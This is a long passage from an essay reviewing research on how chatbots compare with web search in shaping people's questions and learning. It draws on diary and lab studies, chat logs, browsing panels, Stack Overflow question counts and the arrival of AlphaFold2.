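Mittal and colleagues suggest that three features of ChatGPT could narrow people's questions. One is its conversational form, which may lead people to treat it as someone whose job is to help them personally. One participant wrote, "It felt as though I was getting a nutritional coach for free." People tell a coach about their own weight and habits and expect advice in return.

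Saved conversations may also affect what people ask. One participant began a new day's topic by reopening the previous day's conversation and asking for a summary of the lessons so far. Google users had no earlier conversation to return to and typed a new query.

Personalisation can narrow the answer even when the question is broad. One participant asked how much of each macronutrient a person should have, and ChatGPT used details it had saved from the day before to write a guide for that participant. Advice on writing better prompts wouldn't have helped, since the prompt was already broad.

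The experiment compared two products, so it can't show which of these features matters, or whether any of them does. Researchers could test the effect of memory by giving people the same chatbot with memory switched on or off. The day-two prompt also invited everyone to look up recommendations for their own age and fitness goal, which was much easier to do with ChatGPT.

The kind of answer may matter as much as the kind of question. The participant who asked about macronutrients in a balanced meal got a meal plan and accepted the offer of a grocery list. A Google user who made a similar search learned from a dietitian's blog that carbohydrates should supply 45% to 65% of calories. Information gap theory would predict fewer further questions after the meal plan, because it leaves little to wonder about, while someone who reads the percentage still has to work out what it means for breakfast.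 The participant with the plan also expected to keep using ChatGPT for meal plans after the study, so they had less reason to learn how to make one.

### How far to trust the diaries

Only 14 of the 40 people in the ChatGPT group finished, compared with 21 of the 40 in the Google group. Some dropped out, often because they found the diaries and screenshots a burden, and the researchers removed others whose entries were consistently poor. The difference in drop-out rates was not statistically significant, but randomly assigning the original 80 people does not ensure that the 35 who finished were comparable across groups. Among the finishers, 57% of the ChatGPT users had a university, college or graduate education, compared with 76% of the Google users. People with more education may be more used to checking sources, whichever tool they have.

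The 98 ChatGPT entries also came from 14 people, who wrote seven each. Five people who opened narrowly every day could have produced all 32 narrow openings. Two of the three entries that mention checking another source came from one participant. The percentages therefore look much more precise than they are, and Mittal and colleagues warn against treating the counts as quantitative measurements.

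Diary writers also record only what they think is worth mentioning. Someone who visited four websites can write about each of them, while someone who read one answer and doubted part of it may not mention the doubt. One researcher did the final sorting and could hardly avoid knowing which group each entry came from, since the entries describe the tool. Still, the browsing result is more secure than the one on narrow openings, because a gap of 9% against 44% would take a lot of bias to produce and is what one would expect from the design of the two tools.

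On the test, ChatGPT users averaged 11.62 out of 17 points and Google users averaged 12.86. The reported one-sided p-value is 0.069, which means that if the tools made no difference, Google users would still lead by at least this much about 7% of the time. A gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 14% of the time, so the test scores are weak evidence of any difference.

Google users did much better on two of the nine multiple-choice questions. On reading a yogurt label, 95% of them were right, compared with 57% of ChatGPT users, though the groups had done about equally well on the same question before the study. On animal and plant protein, 57% of Google users and 21% of ChatGPT users were right. These results are plausible because some ChatGPT users had complained that they never saw a real food label, or that the chatbot assumed everybody ate meat. But neither difference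 is statistically significant after the usual correction for testing nine questions.

In their abstract, Mittal and colleagues attribute the lower scores to reduced exploration, but in their limitations they say they make no causal claim about that link. It is safer not to treat the link as causal.

### Counting queries

In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), Spatharioti et al. had people make a series of consumer decisions with either an LLM-based search tool or an ordinary one. People using the LLM made fewer queries per decision (1.9 on average against 2.5) and took about half as long (1.6 minutes against 3.4). But their queries were more complex, scoring 3.4 on average against 1.8. If complexity adds up across queries, the LLM users asked for more in total, roughly 6.5 units per decision against 4.5.

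The gap in query complexity also grew as people worked through the decisions. Queries became simpler among users of the ordinary search tool and more complex among LLM users, which suggests that people learn what a tool can handle and adjust their questions to it. If so, an experiment with a single short task will understate the difference.

*Learning and Engaging With AI* (Marois, Lavallée and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in Quebec in which 60 people wrote short answers to questions such as what threatens sea turtles, using either Google without AI summaries or a chatbot. The chatbot group, who could also check its answers on the web, made fewer queries per question (1.4 against 1.8) and visited fewer websites (0.6 against 1.5). They also pasted in the researchers' question unchanged 33% of the time, compared with 14% for the search group.

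People who copy a question into a chatbot skip deciding what to look up. Someone searching the web about sea turtles has to choose a query, such as "sea turtle threats", "sea turtle hunting" or "plastic in the ocean", and each choice may bring up something new. But this mainly shows what people do with somebody else's question, since they can't paste in one that has just occurred to them.

Not every experiment has found that chatbot users enter fewer queries than search users. In *Search or Chat?* (Yu and Karatoprak Ersen, 2026), 194 people used either a search engine or a chatbot to learn about one of four debated statements, such as "bottled water should be banned". Chatbot users wrote an average of 3.1 prompts, while search users typed fewer queries but took 4.2 actions when clicks on results were included. Chatbot users also spent longer, about eight minutes compared with five and a half,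 perhaps because they found the conversation engaging or had longer answers to read.

The counts may differ because buying something or listing threats to turtles has a natural end, while someone arguing about bottled water can always ask the chatbot what the other side would say. Nobody has tested this explanation, but giving the same people both kinds of task would be an easy way to do it.

A count also doesn't show whether questions are one-sided. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) raised that concern. Mittal and colleagues, who share an author with that paper, cite it for the finding that conversation can push people towards personal, opinionated and highly specified inputs. For example, someone might type "bottled water ban" into a search engine, which may return articles from both sides, but ask a chatbot "Isn't it crazy that we still sell bottled water?", which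 shows the answer they would like.

If chatbots did this strongly, people should come away more sure of what they already thought, but Yu and Karatoprak Ersen found no sign of that. About two-thirds of each group kept the same attitude, and 16% of chatbot users moved further in the direction they already leaned, compared with 18% of search users. The researchers counted prompts but didn't score how one-sided they were, so people may have asked leading questions and still received balanced answers. The experiment was also a weak test because it lasted only one session of a few minutes.

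Outside the laboratory, people can use both chatbots and web search. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) found in browsing records from 2019 to 2024 that people visited a greater number of different websites after they began to use LLMs. This increase may have another explanation, since people may start using a chatbot just when they have more to look up.

### What people learned

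Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun, both marketing professors, measured learning on a much larger scale. Their October 2025 paper, *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, covers seven experiments with 10,462 participants. In most of them, according to Melumad's *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*, people used an LLM or ordinary Google results to learn about a practical topic for as long as they liked, then wrote advice to a friend.

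*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first four experiments. In the first, 1,104 people learned how to plant a vegetable garden using ChatGPT or web search, then wrote advice on it. Those using ChatGPT spent less time learning, said they had learned fewer new things, and put less thought into their advice, which was shorter and more alike from person to person. Independent readers who didn't know which tool the writers had used preferred the advice based on web search. In a test with 1,501 of these readers, they rated the LLM-based advice less helpful, informative and trustworthy, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025).

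Melumad and Yun tested whether people learn less from ChatGPT only because it gives them less information. They had 1,979 people type a single query, then showed all of them the same facts, either as linked pages or as a ChatGPT-style summary. The summary still led to shallower knowledge. This is a good test of whether a summary teaches less than links do, but it can't show whether people ask more with a chatbot, because nobody could ask a second question.

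In a later experiment that bears more directly on this, participants used a version of GPT that put live web links beside its summary. Melumad reports that once people had the summary, they weren't motivated to look further into the sources, and they still ended up with shallower knowledge than people who used Google. This fits Nguyen's suggestion that a feeling of clarity ends inquiry. But participants may also have stopped because they were paid a fixed amount to write some advice and the summary gave them enough to write it. Hedrih notes that their pay didn't depend on the advice's quality.

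Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite for learning. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing tool CRISPR) and write an essay on it. In half the sessions, students could use AI and had a ChatGPT account already open. In the other half, they could not use AI and had Google open instead. Everyone then took a five-question test without help.

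Students allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the other group, which answered 56.3% of the questions correctly. The difference is about a third of a question, or 0.27 standard deviations. Contractor and Reyes estimated 0.25 in a March version with 210 students. A week later, when nobody could use AI, the students who had been allowed to use it still scored 5.1 points higher on ten new questions. The essays they wrote that day were also clearer and more relevant to the prompt. They had been more likely to break the rules on the first test, but Contractor and Reyes attribute at most about a third of the immediate gain to this.

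Both groups spent about the same total time learning, but the AI group spent about 48% of it drafting, editing and taking notes, compared with 53% in the other group, and about 49% reading and searching, compared with 45%. At least in this respect, offloading had the effect that Kelly's side expects. ChatGPT took over some of the writing, and students used the time saved to find things out.

Students who used ChatGPT mostly to explain things were 0.29 standard deviations ahead of the comparison group a week later, and those who mostly had it do the work were 0.19 ahead. The second difference could easily be due to chance, and the first almost as easily. Students chose how to use ChatGPT, so the more motivated ones may have been more likely to ask for explanations. Trials that assign people to different styles of chatbot can better separate the effect of how people use a chatbot from the effect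 of motivation.

Contractor and Reyes also found no sign that AI made the essays more alike, whereas Melumad and Yun found that LLM users gave more similar advice. Students had to argue for a position in their essays, so two people with the same facts could still write different things, while advice on planting vegetables leaves less room for variation.

Two of the experiments that counted queries found no clear difference in learning. In Yu and Karatoprak Ersen's experiment, people listed an average of 2.77 new arguments after using the chatbot and 2.58 after using the search engine, and their reasoning was about equally good. But Yu and Karatoprak Ersen planned the experiment to detect a difference of about half a standard deviation, so it would probably miss a gain as small as Middlebury's. In Marois and colleagues' surprise memory test, the chatbot group scored 43% and the search group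 51%. With only 56 people in the analysis, that gap could be due to chance. Chatbot users who checked something on the web at least once scored 51%, and those who never did scored 30%. They chose whether to check, so the ones who did may just have been more careful people.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Participants | Chatbot | Time spent, compared with search | Learning, compared with search |
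|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mittal and colleagues | 35 adults who finished, of 80 | ChatGPT | At least ten minutes a day in both groups | Lower, but not significantly |
| Melumad and Yun | 10,462 people in seven experiments | Mostly ChatGPT or Google's AI summaries | Less | Shallower |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 American undergraduates | GPT-4o, alongside the web | The same | Higher |
| Yu and Karatoprak Ersen | 194 adults, most of them in South Africa | GPT-5 mini | More | No difference |
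| Marois and colleagues | 60 people in Quebec | Phi-3, with the web for checking | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Differences in time probably explain much of the conflict between these results. Melumad and Yun's participants could stop whenever they felt they knew enough, and those with a chatbot reached that point sooner. The Middlebury students had to stay for at least 50 minutes and earned lottery tickets for correct answers, so they had good reason to use any spare time. Contractor and Reyes say that students outside a laboratory may use AI to finish sooner, and that the overall effect on learning could then go either way. Time can't explain all of the conflict, though, since Yu and Karatoprak Ersen's chatbot users spent longer and learned no more.

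The tasks also required different things. A multiple-choice test measures knowledge of facts, which a chatbot can explain quickly. Writing advice from scratch requires people to have organised the facts in their own minds, and reading several web pages makes them do some of that. But the Middlebury students' essays also improved a week later, so the type of test doesn't fully explain the results either.

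The participants differed too. At Middlebury, students in the bottom quarter by grades or admission test scores gained almost nothing from AI (about 0.05 standard deviations), while the other students gained about 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations. These groups are small, but if the pattern is real, results from a college whose students average 1386 on the SAT may not hold for the general public.

Marois and colleagues tested Phi-3, a small model that users may have had good reason to doubt, so their results may not carry over to stronger models. But Melumad and Yun's participants learned less from a summary than from links even when both contained the same facts, a problem that a more accurate chatbot probably would not fix.

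Researchers could help settle the disagreement by randomly assigning people to a chatbot or a search engine, and to either a fixed hour or stopping when they liked, then logging every question. If chatbot users asked more questions than search users in the fixed hour but fewer when they were free to stop, each side would be right about one of these situations.

Even that would not show which subjects people choose to ask about, because the researchers picked the topic in all of these experiments. Mittal and colleagues did collect some relevant data. Each day they also asked participants to describe at least one other thing they had wanted to know and how they had looked for it, but they analysed only the entries about nutrition.

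## Records of the questions people put to chatbots and to each other

Some people who use chatbots at home or at work leave a record of the questions they chose to ask. Researchers have studied these records in chat logs, browsing histories and public forums. Each source covers only part of what a person asks, and nobody assigned the people in it to use a chatbot or go without one.

### What people type into ChatGPT

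Yu and colleagues took their 234,839 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that people had with ChatGPT from 2023 to 2025 through websites run by the Allen Institute, an American research organisation. To estimate how many of the inputs a search engine could have answered, they had a language model label 3,000 inputs, had people correct the labels, and trained a classifier on the result to sort the rest. The classifier labelled 21% of inputs searchable and 79% not, and the searchable share fell over the period. When people checked 100 pairs, each with one input of either kind, the classifier was right 91% of the time. It labelled an input searchable only when its confidence was at least 90%, so doubtful cases went into the other group and the 79% is probably a little high.

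Yu and colleagues take the 79% as a sign that ChatGPT widens what people inquire into, but the most common uses in that group are creating images, writing fiction, role-play and editing. Someone who asks for a politer version of an email isn't inquiring into anything. Before ChatGPT, they would have rewritten it themselves or asked a colleague. Only four of the 24 topics leaned towards searchable inputs: specific facts, tourism, advice and calculations.

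Their other evidence, that non-searchable inputs spread over a wider area, is weaker still because it depends on a few extreme inputs in a much larger group. To find out whether people's curiosity has widened, researchers would have to drop the writing tasks, sample equal numbers of inputs from each group, and compare them with what the same people asked before they had a chatbot, which WildChat does not record.

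Requests for information were more common in a smaller log. Starting in May 2025, Gholami and colleagues recorded the browsing of 226 people in the United States who had installed tracking software in Chrome, and sorted their chatbot conversations by purpose. About 67% sought information, and 32% asked the chatbot to produce something. Of those seeking information, about 60% asked for an explanation or a concept, 24% for a summary and 4% for a fact. Requests for explanations or concepts therefore made up roughly 40% of all the conversations, and requests for plain facts only 3%.

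This may support Kelly's side, since explanations go deeper than facts, or it may only show that people bring each kind of question to the tool that suits it. They can still look up a date in a search engine, and many probably always wanted explanations but typed keywords because search engines handled those best. The two logs don't contradict each other, because a request can seek information that no web page provides, such as an explanation of a clause in one's own lease.

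### What happens as a conversation goes on

In the longer conversations that Yu and colleagues studied, people's inputs gradually became less varied. The average variety score fell by 4.6% between the first turn and the 70th. In a sample of conversations the researchers read, people tended to ask follow-up questions that depended heavily on the chatbot's last reply.

Whether that is bad depends on what one wants from a conversation. Someone who spends 70 turns on the Black Death, moving from dates to causes to how historians estimate the deaths, gets narrower by this measure while learning about the subject in more depth. The people who reach a 70th turn are also unusual. Many of them are probably writing long stories with the chatbot, since the log contains so much fiction, and if so, the fall is weak evidence about curiosity.

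Yu and colleagues also tested whether varied answers lead to varied questions. In a regression that controlled for how varied the user's current input was, a reply that was one standard deviation more varied was followed by an input that was 0.50% more varied. They suggest that more varied answers might inspire people to explore more widely.

The link is a correlation, and people's existing interests could explain it. Someone with an unusual interest may ask a series of unusual questions and get unusual answers without the answers influencing the questions. Controlling for the current input removes only part of this problem, because one short message is a poor record of a person's interests. The effect is also small. A reply would have to be about nine standard deviations more varied to offset the 4.6% fall in one step, though a small effect could add up if it were repeated at every turn.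 An experiment could settle fairly cheaply whether replies influence the next question by giving some users a reply that presents several competing accounts and others a reply that presents one, then comparing what they ask next.

### How varied the answers are

Yu and colleagues also put the same searchable questions to Google and found that ChatGPT's answers were less varied, scoring 1.027 against 1.052 for Google's top five results. The pattern held when they used only the top result, so the difference wasn't just due to Google supplying more text. On creative topics, ChatGPT's answers were more varied. These scores measure how far answers lie from the average of all the answers, not how much several answers to one question differ. They may also reflect writing style, since ChatGPT writes in much the same style throughout and web pages have thousands of authors.

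Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, counted claims instead. They tested 27 language models on 155 topics, from democracy to K-pop, with 200 differently worded requests for each topic. Another model split the 1.7 million replies into 70 million separate claims, and a program grouped the claims that meant the same thing. They then calculated a score that ecologists use for the variety of species in a habitat:

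diversity = exp(−(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ))

Here p₁ is the share of all claims that belong to the first group, and so on. The result is the number of equally common claims that would be just as varied. A model that makes four claims about a topic equally often scores 4. If one of the four makes up 70% of what it writes and the others 10% each, the model scores about 2.6, because readers will mostly see the same claim.

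The most varied model, GPT-5, averaged 2,621 on this scale, and the top 40 Google results for each topic averaged 3,110, or 18.7% more. Wright and colleagues call this a lower bound, partly because they searched only for the topic's name. Across all the models, the average was about 940 when they answered from memory and about 1,600 when they had search results to read first. Newer models were more varied than older ones in every family except Alibaba's Qwen, so the gap has been closing.

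Smaller models gave more varied answers than larger ones. Wright and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise more and so repeat the same things. Error could also explain part of the difference, since the measure counts invented claims too, and smaller models probably invent more. Errors could likewise add to the variety measured in web pages, so more variety is not always better for the reader.

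The finding matters most for the questions that groups of people ask, because no single person reads 200 replies or 40 web pages about democracy. If a thousand people each ask a chatbot about democracy, the replies they get will overlap more than the pages a thousand searchers might open. People who have read the same claims are more likely to wonder about the same things, so the chatbot users would resemble the students who found the same list of uses for an umbrella. This is only an inference, because Wright and colleagues had no human readers in their study.

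They also compared the models' claims about particular countries with Wikipedia in English and in the local language. The claims matched the English version significantly more for five of the eight countries, and did not match the local version more for any. If an answer about a foreign war leaves out how people there describe it, the reader has less reason to ask why the accounts differ.

### What people do before and after they ask

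Chat logs do not record what people do outside the chatbot. In *The New Shape of Search*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) used a panel of people in the United States and Britain who had agreed to have their devices monitored, and matched their prompts, searches and page visits by time for February 2026. They split each person's activity into sessions at gaps of more than 30 minutes, then compared sessions that included a chatbot with the same users' sessions that included a search engine but no chatbot.

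| What happened in the session | Chatbot sessions | Search sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing on the web outside the chatbot or the search | 34.1% | 19.5% |
| Visited a page before the first prompt or search | 45.5% | 46.7% |
| Visited a page after the last prompt or search | 38.9% | 60.2% |

Iannelli and Ai stress that reading usually comes after a search, but more often before than after a chatbot query. The table shows that nearly all of the difference is in what people did afterwards. They were about equally likely to have been reading before they used either tool, but much less likely to read on after a chatbot replied than after a search.

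A search engine mostly supplies links, so people have to open a page to get an answer, whereas a chatbot's answer is already on the screen. The last row therefore partly compares people who still need an answer with people who already have one, and it does not establish that the chatbot ended their inquiry. Better evidence is that 19.0% of chatbot sessions consisted of a single prompt and reply, with no other web activity. Those people stopped for at least half an hour, but they may have been satisfied, been called away or carried on in a phone app, which the monitoring software did not cover.

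The figure of one session in three isn't very stable. It was 50.9% in the United States and 20.7% in Britain, and 48.8% for Gemini and 27.3% for ChatGPT. It also depends on the 30-minute gap, since a shorter gap produces more isolated sessions and a longer one fewer. Still, chatbot sessions were more self-contained than search sessions in every split, and again in March. Iannelli and Ai work at the company Scrunch AI and don't disclose the size of the panel, which they consider commercially sensitive. They make no claim about causes.

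Gholami and colleagues found that people visited more websites after they started using a chatbot. They compared 4,394 people in a commercial panel who started between August 2023 and January 2024 with people who hadn't yet started. The increase was immediate, then shrank, but was still there 12 weeks later. An immediate jump makes sense if people turn to a chatbot when they start a big task, such as planning a move. If the chatbot were teaching them to explore, the number of sites should have risen gradually.

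Gholami and colleagues' Chrome users visited an average of 20.8 websites in sessions that combined a chatbot with a search engine, 17.1 in sessions with only a search engine, and about 6 in sessions with only a chatbot. But chatbot-only sessions were short, and people also visited about 6 sites in sessions with neither tool. After the researchers adjusted for session length and differences between users, chatbot-only sessions had 0.4 fewer sites than search-only sessions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Mixed sessions still had about two more sites than search-only sessions.

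People also browsed more when Google showed an AI Overview, its written summary. In search-only sessions, they visited 17.2 sites when a summary appeared and 12.1 when none did. Google doesn't show summaries at random, and they often appear for questions that need several sources anyway. The controls reduced the difference to 1.7–2.6 sites but could not remove this problem.

Neither study recorded how many subjects people were curious about. The number of websites a person visits doesn't show this, because someone can ask a chatbot about bees, tides and tax on a single website, or open 20 sites to compare prices for one pair of shoes.

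### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

Public forums keep the text, date and author of every question, including those from long before chatbots existed. Stack Overflow has been the largest for programmers since 2008. Users post a question, label it with tags such as "python", and vote on the answers. After ChatGPT appeared, the site banned AI-written posts, so its posts are mostly written by people, though some users have broken the rule.

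PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026), a report from a marketing news site, gives counts from Stack Overflow's own database. Users posted 207,204 questions in March 2014, the busiest month, and 1,442 in July 2026. The database leaves out deleted questions, so the count for a given month shrinks over time. Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* reported 3,862 questions for December 2025, while the later count that PPC Land used has 3,314.

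Poleg cautions in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that post volume was already falling before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and that a moderators' strike and changes to the site's AI policy in 2023 also affected the numbers. New users had long complained that the site was unfriendly. So a before-and-after count of posts can't show how much of the decline ChatGPT caused.

The cleanest estimate comes from del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*. They compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites whose users had less access to ChatGPT or less use for it. Two were for programmers in Russia and China, where OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT, and two were for mathematics, which it then did poorly. Posts on Stack Overflow, counting both questions and answers, fell from about 60,000 a week to 40,000 within six months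 of ChatGPT's release. Relative to the other sites, the fall was about 25%. The data stop in May 2023, just before the moderators' strike began, so the strike can't explain the fall. The true effect was probably larger, since some people in Russia and China used ChatGPT anyway.

Posting fell by similar proportions among new users and among those with more than 100 earlier posts, and the votes that posts received hardly changed. This is some evidence that the questions that moved to chatbots weren't only beginners' questions or poor ones. It doesn't rule out that easy questions moved first, because experts ask them too, especially about a language they rarely use, and a clear, easy question can get plenty of votes.

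### The share of hard questions and the number of them

*Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (2025) compared the difficulty of questions in those first six months with the same months a year earlier, using a model trained on questions already labeled with one of three difficulty levels. Questions became slightly harder. For questions about the Java programming language, difficulty rose by 11% of a standard deviation, which would move an average question from the 50th to about the 54th percentile of the earlier questions.

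The change looks much bigger over three years. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a language model label 54,600 questions about the programming language Python as basic, intermediate or advanced. The model used the same rubric throughout, so a question didn't become "basic" just because a chatbot could now answer it. Basic questions fell from an average of 33.5% of the total before ChatGPT to 6.7% by November 2025, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%.

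These labels are rough. Four trained people first labelled 324 questions, and all four agreed on only 124 of them. Han and colleagues checked the model against those 124, which are presumably the clearest cases, so it may do worse on the rest. A second measure, which counts the branches and loops in the code people posted, also rose, but across 13 languages it was only about 4.9% above its earlier trend after three years. Complex code isn't the same as difficulty, since a hard question can contain just two lines of code, and the two measures match only in direction.

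As on the gardeners' forum, a rising share of hard questions need not mean that people ask more of them. The share of advanced questions on Stack Overflow rose from 15% to 53.8%, but the site's total volume fell to 8% of its old level, so the number of advanced questions fell by about 70%.

The table applies the Python shares to PPC Land's yearly totals for the whole site. Han and colleagues report only the shares at the start and end, so those for the years between are estimated by assuming a steady change.

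| Year | Questions posted | Advanced share | Advanced questions | Basic share | Basic questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,336,266 | 15.0% | 200,000 | 33.5% | 448,000 |
| 2023 | 788,512 | 22.6% | 178,000 | 28.3% | 223,000 |
| 2024 | 398,648 | 35.6% | 142,000 | 19.3% | 77,000 |
| 2025 | 108,981 | 48.5% | 53,000 | 10.3% | 11,000 |

So if the share of advanced questions changed steadily, their number fell every year, slowly at first and then fast. But if the share averaged more than about 25% in 2023, the number briefly rose. Whatever the share, there were fewer advanced questions in 2025 than in 2022, because the total number of questions posted in 2025 was below the 200,000 advanced ones of 2022.

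Some of that fall would have happened without ChatGPT. The number of questions fell by about 15% a year between 2020 and 2022. If that rate had continued and the mix of difficulty levels had stayed the same, users would have posted about 817,000 questions in 2025, including about 123,000 advanced and 274,000 basic ones. The actual number of advanced questions was about 57% below this projection, and the number of basic ones was about 96% below. The projection is crude because the pandemic lifted the 2020 total and made the later decline look steeper. A gentler trend would make both gaps larger.

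Easy questions on Stack Overflow therefore declined sooner and further than hard ones, but most of the hard ones disappeared too. About half of the very few questions that remain are hard, so the share of hard questions has risen even though their number has fallen.

Han and colleagues also argue that the loss of easy questions happened almost entirely in well-documented subjects, which chatbots should handle best. Their evidence is thin. The share of basic questions fell by about 0.13 percentage points a week relative to its earlier trend among questions with common tags, and by about 0.11 among those with rare tags. Only the first figure was statistically significant, but the two are nearly equal, and the second is probably noisier because rare tags have few questions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues offer better support, having found larger relative declines in the most widely used programming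 languages, such as Python and JavaScript, for which ChatGPT had the most text to learn from.

### Questions that combine subjects for the first time

Simin Li of Tulane University and Neha Sharma of the Wharton School studied novelty in about 9.3 million Stack Overflow questions from 2018 to 2023. According to the school's publication, Knowledge at Wharton, they counted a question as novel if its tags had never appeared together before. After ChatGPT's launch, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%, or about 10,669 a month, while novel questions rose by 3.9%, or about 1,672 a month. Seven months after the launch, novel questions made up 40.9% of the total, their highest share since at least 2020.

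This is the best sign of a real increase on the site, and its effect on the share of novel questions can be separated from the effect of the fall in repeated ones. The percentages imply that, without ChatGPT, people would have asked about 79,600 repeated questions and 42,900 novel ones a month, so 35.0% would have been novel. With the changes Li and Sharma found, the share is 39.2%. If repeated questions had fallen but novel ones had stayed at 42,900, it would have been 38.3%. So roughly four-fifths of the rise came from the fall in repeated questions, and about a fifth from people asking more novel ones.

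The extra novel questions didn't last, whatever caused them. In 2025, the whole site received about 9,100 questions a month. Even if all of them had been novel, that would be only about a fifth of the 42,900 a month expected without ChatGPT, based on Li and Sharma's figures.

The increase in novel questions could also have come from new technology. When programmers start using a new tool, its tag has never appeared beside most others, so almost any question about it counts as novel. Language models were such a tool, and Han and colleagues report that the tag for OpenAI's programming interface rose from 0.008% to 0.150% of all tags in their data. Sharma says novel questions are not necessarily about AI, and that many combine niche areas of expertise. If so, ready answers may have helped programmers get far enough with two unfamiliar tools to run into a problem nobody had written about. Otherwise,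 programmers just had something new to ask about, as they did when smartphones came out.

### Who changed their questions

The mix of questions on a forum can change because members ask different things or because some members leave. In *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) separated these causes partly by sorting users by their activity in the year before ChatGPT launched. They classed users with at least ten posts as consumers if they mostly asked questions and as producers if they mostly answered them, and tracked each group for a year after the launch. Users posted 1.8 million questions over the two years.

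The consumers posted fewer questions and more answers. Their answers became more like ChatGPT's, and other users accepted a smaller share of them. The producers, about 20,000 people, asked as many questions as before, as far as the data can show, but more of these were about new and fast-growing topics.

Displacement alone doesn't explain that very well. If the producers had only taken their routine questions to ChatGPT, they should have posted fewer questions in total. Instead, newer questions seem to have replaced the routine ones. This is roughly what Kelly would predict for people who already know a lot, and it fits the idea that a tool frees experts to work on the next problem. But everyone had plenty of new topics to ask about in 2023, and the study has no comparison site, so it can't separate the effect of ready answers from the effect of having a new technology to ask about. Producers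 also post few questions by definition, so the study could have missed a modest drop in their total.

The consumers' move to the chatbot is easy to explain, because they had mostly come to Stack Overflow for answers and the chatbot was quicker. Stack Overflow's records can't show whether they asked the chatbot the same questions, better ones or more of them.

### Where the missing questions went

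Nobody has followed the same programmers from Stack Overflow into their chats, but very little chatbot use would be enough to replace the questions the site lost. Stack Overflow received about 42,000 questions a week in 2016, its peak year. If one in every thousand of ChatGPT's billion weekly users asked one programming question a week, that would be a million questions. The real number is unknown, but programmers almost certainly ask more questions in total than they did before chatbots, and nearly all of them in private.

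Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that, in a 2023 survey of about 89,000 developers, those who used ChatGPT were less likely to visit Stack Overflow regularly or post there than developers of similar age, experience and occupation who did not use it. Han and colleagues cite a study that found no comparable decline on Reddit, where people go more for company, so programmers had not simply tired of forums. Most of the fall below trend therefore looks like displacement, including the fall in hard questions, since the number of advanced questions dropped fastest in the years when chatbots were improving quickly.

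A second process probably added to it. Kim and colleagues found that the producers wrote fewer answers after ChatGPT appeared. A programmer with a hard problem who expects to wait days for a reply, or to get none, has less reason to post it, and every question that goes elsewhere gives the remaining experts less reason to visit. Some hard questions may never have been asked, even to a chatbot.

Whether a question has moved to a chatbot or is no longer asked matters less for shared knowledge, because a fix that a chatbot supplies stays in a private conversation. That may help the company that runs the chatbot, but it does not help the public. The site's decline fits the first step in Acemoglu and colleagues' model of knowledge collapse, in which people contribute less to the common stock. The counts don't establish the later step, in which AI advice gets worse because the stock has shrunk.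 Companies can also learn from users' chats and from the software that programmers publish.

To measure displacement properly, researchers need the text of what the same people ask in each place. Iannelli and Ai's panel links chats with searches, but to protect privacy they kept only the times and lengths of prompts. Gholami and colleagues use software that records search queries and whole chatbot conversations, and they hope to recruit about 1,200 people. Recording started in May 2025, when many participants already used a chatbot, so the data can show how people divide their questions between tools but not what most of them asked before they used chatbots.

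## What scientists chose to study once AI supplied answers

Scientists leave a better record of their questions than programmers do. A paper shows its topic, date and authors, and nearly all journals require biologists who work out a protein's shape to deposit it in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. In July 2021, Google DeepMind released AlphaFold2's predictions of protein shapes, which suddenly gave biologists ready answers to a question that had been among their slowest to answer. Researchers can use these records to compare what biologists studied before and after that date.

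### What AlphaFold2 answered

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a particular shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does. A drug can bind to a protein only where its shape fits. Aspirin, for example, works by binding to two enzymes that help produce pain and fever signals.

Biologists can cheaply read the order of a protein's amino acids from DNA, but finding its shape used to take an experiment. In the most common method, X-ray crystallography, a team gets cells to make the protein, purifies it, grows it into a crystal, fires X-rays at the crystal and works out the shape from the pattern of scattered rays. Any step can fail. Mohnen and Gans report that in an American programme that ran from 2000 to 2017, fewer than 3% of the chosen proteins got a structure in the archive. Hill and Stein (2026) say in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes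 Science* that one structure can take months to years and cost $100,000 or more. After five decades of experiments, fewer than 0.1% of known proteins had a structure.

Computing a protein's shape was also hard, since even a small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10⁴⁷ possible shapes. In a contest held every two years, teams predicted structures that experimenters had found but not yet published. Until 2016 the winners rarely scored above 40 out of 100. The first AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold2 scored nearly 90 in 2020, about the level the judges considered equal to an experiment. DeepMind released 365,000 predicted structures in July 2021, and a year later its free database covered more than 200 million proteins.

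Biologists can still learn things from experiments that AlphaFold2's predictions don't show. Hill and Stein cite a comparison in which about 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold2 placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of place. AlphaFold2 also usually predicts one default shape for each protein, but many proteins change shape when they bind to a drug or another protein.

### Experimenters kept working

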